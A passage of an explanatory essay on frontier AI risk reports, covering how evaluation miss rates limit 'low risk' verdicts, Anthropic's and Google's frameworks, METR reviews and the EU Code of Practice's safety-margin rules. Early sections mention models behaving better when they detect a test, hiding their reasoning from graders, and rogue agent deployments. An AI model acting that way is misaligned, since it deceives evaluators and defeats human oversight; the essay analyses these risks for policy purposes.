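Bayes' theorem shows how weak. The numbers here are made up. Suppose an expert starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high and an 80 percent chance that it is low. If the risk is low, the method returns "low" 95 percent of the time. If the risk is high, the method misses it and returns "low" with probability *m*, the miss rate. After a "low" verdict, the probability that the risk is high is:

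0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8 × 0.95)

| Miss rate (made up) | Probability of high risk after a "low" verdict |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 11.6% |
| 80% | 17.4% |
| 95% | 20% |

With a miss rate of 10 percent, the verdict lowers the expert's estimate of the risk from 20 percent to under 3 percent. With a miss rate of 80 percent, the estimate hardly changes. At 95 percent, the expert learns nothing because the method gives the same answer whatever the truth is. Repeating the assessment wouldn't help much, because a model that fools a method once will probably fool it again.

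METR's doubt therefore means that the expert has to rely mostly on other information, such as the models' capabilities, as METR more or less did. The doubt is not evidence that the risk is high.

The same reasoning applies to distance. The upper bound on a persuasion score comes from sampling error, and the equivalent bound for a verdict in words is the level of risk at which the method would return "low" only 5 percent of the time. If the method would still miss half of all cases in which the risk is ten times what Anthropic considers low, a "low" verdict can't rule out a tenfold error. Without an estimate of the miss rate at any level of risk, the verdict has no upper bound.

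Evaluation awareness is a particular problem here because misaligned models are the ones with a reason to behave better in a test, which raises the miss rate. Training can also raise it. Mowshowitz's list of problems in the August report includes training that exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". This could teach a model to hide its reasoning, the risk that Google tries to avoid with Argon.

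Developers can estimate the miss rate by deliberately training flawed models and checking how many of them their tests catch. If the tests caught 20 out of 20, the miss rate for that kind of flaw would be at most 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence, and the probability of high risk in the example would fall below 4 percent. Planted flaws might be easier to find than natural ones, so these estimates could still be optimistic. Anthropic plans to test its auditing methods with adversarial red-teaming, in which people try to defeat them. Publishing a detection rate from that work would answer METR better than publishing a longer report.

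### The case for an argument instead of a number

Anthropic prefers to make a "strong argument" for safety because it doesn't think it can specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2023 it promised a sixfold compute buffer, but a year later it admitted that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions for a buffer of that size. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company also found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

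For misalignment, this preference seems right. xAI's 50 percent limit on dishonesty was easy to check, but readers could learn little from it about the danger xAI feared. No single test score covers what a model can do, what it tends to do and what would stop it, but an argument can combine all three.

The drawback is that Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument. It acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, and says that outside bodies should ideally decide. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that "the central principle is trust" because the policy is flexible and Anthropic can change it at any time.

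Anthropic already uses numbers to define its automated research threshold. It treats the threshold as crossed if models could replace its entire research staff at competitive costs (within a factor of five), or if AI research automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Because Anthropic had published a definition, readers of version 3.0 could point out that the wording on pace was unclear and might have meant doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified it within six weeks. It could also define "low" risk by giving even a rough range of probabilities.

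### What an outside reviewer can see

METR's main advantage over an ordinary reader is access to unpublished evidence. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic gave it an unredacted report and other unpublished material, which METR (2026) considered alongside its own measurements of the model. In October, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report led METR to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

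The reviews also put pressure on Anthropic to improve its arguments. It revised the Opus 4.6 report within three weeks, and METR reviewed both versions. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to publish changes. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI have published results from outside testers, but their reports gave persuasion verdicts without a comparable public review of whether the evidence supported them.

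Google, Meta and OpenAI took part with Anthropic in a different METR exercise, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assessed the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission or control. That is a misalignment risk, so the report doesn't help readers judge Google's manipulation threshold.

Anthropic selects its own outside reviewers, although they can't have a financial interest in the company and are free to publish criticism. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, has had the power to approve them. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a model has crossed the automated AI research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public report. The policy doesn't require any argument about persuasion, so reviewers of these risk reports have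 no persuasion verdict to check.

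## The European Code of Practice and its safety margin requirement

European rules require a developer to apply a safety margin when it decides that a risk is acceptable, and to explain that margin to a regulator. The developer doesn't have to publish the margin or express it as a number.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that build general-purpose AI models. Article 55 adds more for the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, security, rights or society. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published on July 10, 2025, gives the details.

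The Code is voluntary. A company that signs it can use it to show that it meets the Act, although following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta didn't sign, as Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, so it has to show compliance another way.

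### Every signatory needs a manipulation tier

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the deliberate distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large groups or at people who make important decisions. Deception counts both as a method of manipulation and as a possible cause of loss of control.

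Measure 4.1 covers how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each named risk, the company must define risk tiers that meet three conditions:

- They describe what the model can do, though they may also include its propensities or an estimate of the risk.
- They are measurable.
- At least one of them is a tier that the model has not reached.

A company may use different criteria for other systemic risks if tiers are unsuitable, but it must use tiers for the four named risks, which include manipulation. A signatory therefore can't cite immature science as a reason to set no manipulation threshold, as Anthropic did in 2025. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the Code appeared, but it still needs a manipulation tier somewhere if it relies on the Code. Since one tier must always be above the model, there is always, in principle, a distance between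 the model and a threshold.

The chapter doesn't define "measurable", which is the requirement's weak point. Google DeepMind defines its critical capability level (CCL) for manipulation in words, but it could argue that its alert threshold makes the CCL measurable, or that expert judgement is a kind of measurement. A strict reader could reply that two evaluators with the same data might disagree about whether a model had reached the CCL.

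### What the margin has to cover

When a company compares a model with its tiers, Measure 4.1 requires it to include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must account for three kinds of uncertainty. The examples in the middle column come from the Code, and those on the right apply them to manipulation.

| Uncertainty about | Example in the Code | What it could mean for manipulation |
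|---|---|---|
| Sources of the risk | Capabilities improve after the assessment | An update makes the model more persuasive |
| The assessment | Weak elicitation, or a poor record of similar assessments | A better prompt would have raised the score |
| Safeguards | Users circumvent or disable them | A fraudster gets around the model's refusals |

The Code's safety margin is broader than Google DeepMind's because it also covers safeguard failures and future progress. Google leaves future progress to its safety buffer. Safeguard failures matter less when a company bases its verdict on capability alone, because a model that can't manipulate people well enough to reach the risk tier would be below it even without safeguards.

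The reference to past accuracy is a good idea that few developers seem to have adopted publicly. If a company had judged ten models to be well below a tier, and three of their successors had reached it sooner than expected, its next margin should be wider. Measure 1.1 of the Code creates a record for checking past accuracy, because it requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and to explain its assumptions.

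But the Code sets no minimum size, unit or formula for the margin. Measure 3.4 lets companies estimate risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so a margin in words seems to be permitted too. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk. A company could state, as its margin, that its experts leaned towards caution in close cases. The regulator could object that this was inadequate, but it could not cite a minimum in the Code.

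A second margin clause, in Appendix 2.2, applies to models that a company considers about as safe as one it has already assessed. The newer model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and must have no known difference that would raise the risk. The company must also include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information. Google used similar reasoning in its verdict on Gemini 3 Flash, and the clause has the same weakness for manipulation, because a lightweight benchmark may miss a gain in persuasiveness.

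### What the regulator gets and what the public gets

Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. They must write a Model Report before putting a model on the market. Measure 7.2 requires the report to give a detailed justification for accepting the risks, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". Signatories must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

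Measure 7.3 also requires the report to include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and to explain how the company ran and scored each test and drew out the model's abilities. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the AI Office should be able to read some of the conversations in a manipulation study. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, which would help the AI Office judge whether the allowance for progress is large enough.

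The AI Office gets all this without redactions, except where national security law requires them (Measure 7.7). It can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company must first send an interim report that includes the details of the margin.

The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, a company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information. Measure 10.2 doesn't mention safety margins, so a company may have set one and explained it to the AI Office even if its public model card doesn't give one.

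The Code also allows the level of detail to vary with the risk. This is sensible in general, but slightly circular when a company reports that its model is below a threshold. The company could justify a short account of manipulation by saying that its model is far below the tier, but readers need the longer account to check that claim.

### Gemini 3 Pro as an example

Google had signed the Code by the time it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The duties already applied then, although the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The table compares what the Code requires Google to give the AI Office with what Google published about manipulation.

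| Required for the AI Office | Published for Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|
| A measurable tier that the model hasn't reached (Measure 4.1) | A CCL in words, and an alert threshold without a value |
| Test results and scoring (7.3) | A study of 610 people, with odds ratios in a chart but no base rate |
| How the tester drew out the model's abilities (7.3) | Instructions to persuade, with a list of manipulative techniques |
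| Details of the safety margin (7.2) | A statement that the decision includes a margin, but no size |
| Conditions that would undo the verdict (7.2) | None for manipulation |

The public documents describe fairly well how Google tested the model, but they poorly explain how it got from the results to the verdict. Google may have given the AI Office everything in the left column, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

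The AI Office could also question the study itself. The Code requires tests of high scientific rigour, and its glossary mentions adequate sample sizes and statistical power as ways to show this. Google may have based its margin on the finding that Gemini 3 Pro was no more manipulative than its predecessor, but the comparison probably had too few participants to support that finding.

### The margin in company frameworks

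METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code. It is written from the point of view of a hypothetical developer, so it isn't evidence of any real company's policy, and METR doesn't present it as a recommendation. But it shows which parts of the Code are hard to fill in.

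For hacking, METR suggests a tier that a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For manipulation, METR tells the developer to define a measurable tier but leaves the entry blank ("Risk tier: …") in both the August and the November 2025 versions. METR still lists safeguards for this tier, such as a ban on manipulative uses and a commitment not to train the model to influence opinions covertly. Its paragraph on safety margins repeats the Code's three kinds of uncertainty almost word for word and gives no number.

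xAI's June 2026 framework likewise promises margins without giving their size. In it, xAI commits to a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. The Code is stricter for a company's most capable models, requiring an updated report based on a full assessment every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed (Measure 7.6). The interval affects how large the margin needs to be. If a model's odds ratio could grow by a factor of 1.5 in six months, it could grow by a factor of 2.25 in a year.

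Anthropic's published summary of its compliance framework mentions tiers but doesn't define one for manipulation, and Google doesn't say how large its safety margin is. These gaps may exist only in the public versions, because the Code lets companies publish a summary of their framework while giving the AI Office an unredacted copy (Measure 1.4).

### Enforcement by the end of 2026

The Commission's powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission told providers of the most advanced models to address risks including harmful manipulation, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026).

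A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus didn't delay any of this. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29. One group of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the Polish broadcaster TVN24 that about ten companies with the most advanced models received these requests, along with guidance on how outside evaluations should work. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI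 and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

None of these accounts mentions the AI Office asking about safety margins or manipulation, but it may have done so privately. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office prefers to start with informal compliance talks and use its formal powers when those fall short.

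The AI Office doesn't appear to have published any guidance on how large a margin should be, and official guidance so far has mostly concerned other parts of the chapter. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers who inside a company should be responsible for risk. At a July meeting with signatories, the AI Office discussed monitoring after release and "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company judge a model by how much risk it adds to what already exists. The AI Office would accept these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. That restriction could matter for manipulation, because a company might otherwise argue that a very persuasive model is acceptable when its rivals' models are just as persuasive.

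### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The clause, which METR quotes in its template, allows several tiers of thresholds but doesn't require developers to give a model's distance from a threshold or a safety margin. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it doesn't appear to require either one.

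The European approach is therefore stricter about the margin than California's, but companies explain the margin to a regulator, the AI Office. The AI Office should be able to learn how close a model came to its threshold, though the European public may not be able to. Californians can read a company's framework and still not learn this.

### Should the margin be a number?

People who want numbers argue that nobody can check a margin of unstated size, because a company can always claim to have included one. In a November open letter, several civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, made the related complaint that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the EU should therefore build the capacity to verify claims such as test results. Verification is much easier if the company has committed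 to a figure.

The argument against stating the margin as a number is that it would give a false impression of precision. METR notes in its template that there is no clear way to translate benchmark scores into a capacity for real-world harm, and manipulation is probably one of the hardest cases. If the tier itself is a guess, a margin calculated to one decimal place may only make it seem more rigorous than it is.

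Suppose, for example, that Google had set its manipulation tier at an odds ratio of 10. Gemini 3 Pro's highest score was about 3.6, and a rough allowance for sampling error raises it to 5.1. If Google allowed a factor of 1.3 for better elicitation and 1.5 for progress, the total would be 5.1 × 1.3 × 1.5, or about 9.9, just below the tier. A regulator could object that 1.3 was too low, since 1.4 would bring the total to 10.7, above the tier. A sceptic could reply that the difference between 9.9 and 10.7 is meaningless when nobody knows whether severe harm starts at an odds ratio of 5 or 50.

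The sceptic is right about the tier, but that seems a poor reason to leave out the other figures. Sampling error, elicitation and progress all affect the test score, and a company can estimate their effects without knowing how a score translates into harm. It could give these estimates as numbers, preferably ranges, and explain its choice of tier in words. A company could choose allowances that keep its model below the tier, but it could do the same with a margin described in words, and that would be harder to detect.

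The Code already partly does this. When a company states the conditions under which its justification would fail, it could name a score, and anyone who saw both that score and the model's could calculate the distance between them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices about safety visible without dictating them. Applied to margins, it could require a company to disclose whether its margin is a number, what it covers and who decided that it was large enough. The AI Office could start asking for this without amending the Code, because it can already demand the information it needs to check compliance with Article 55.
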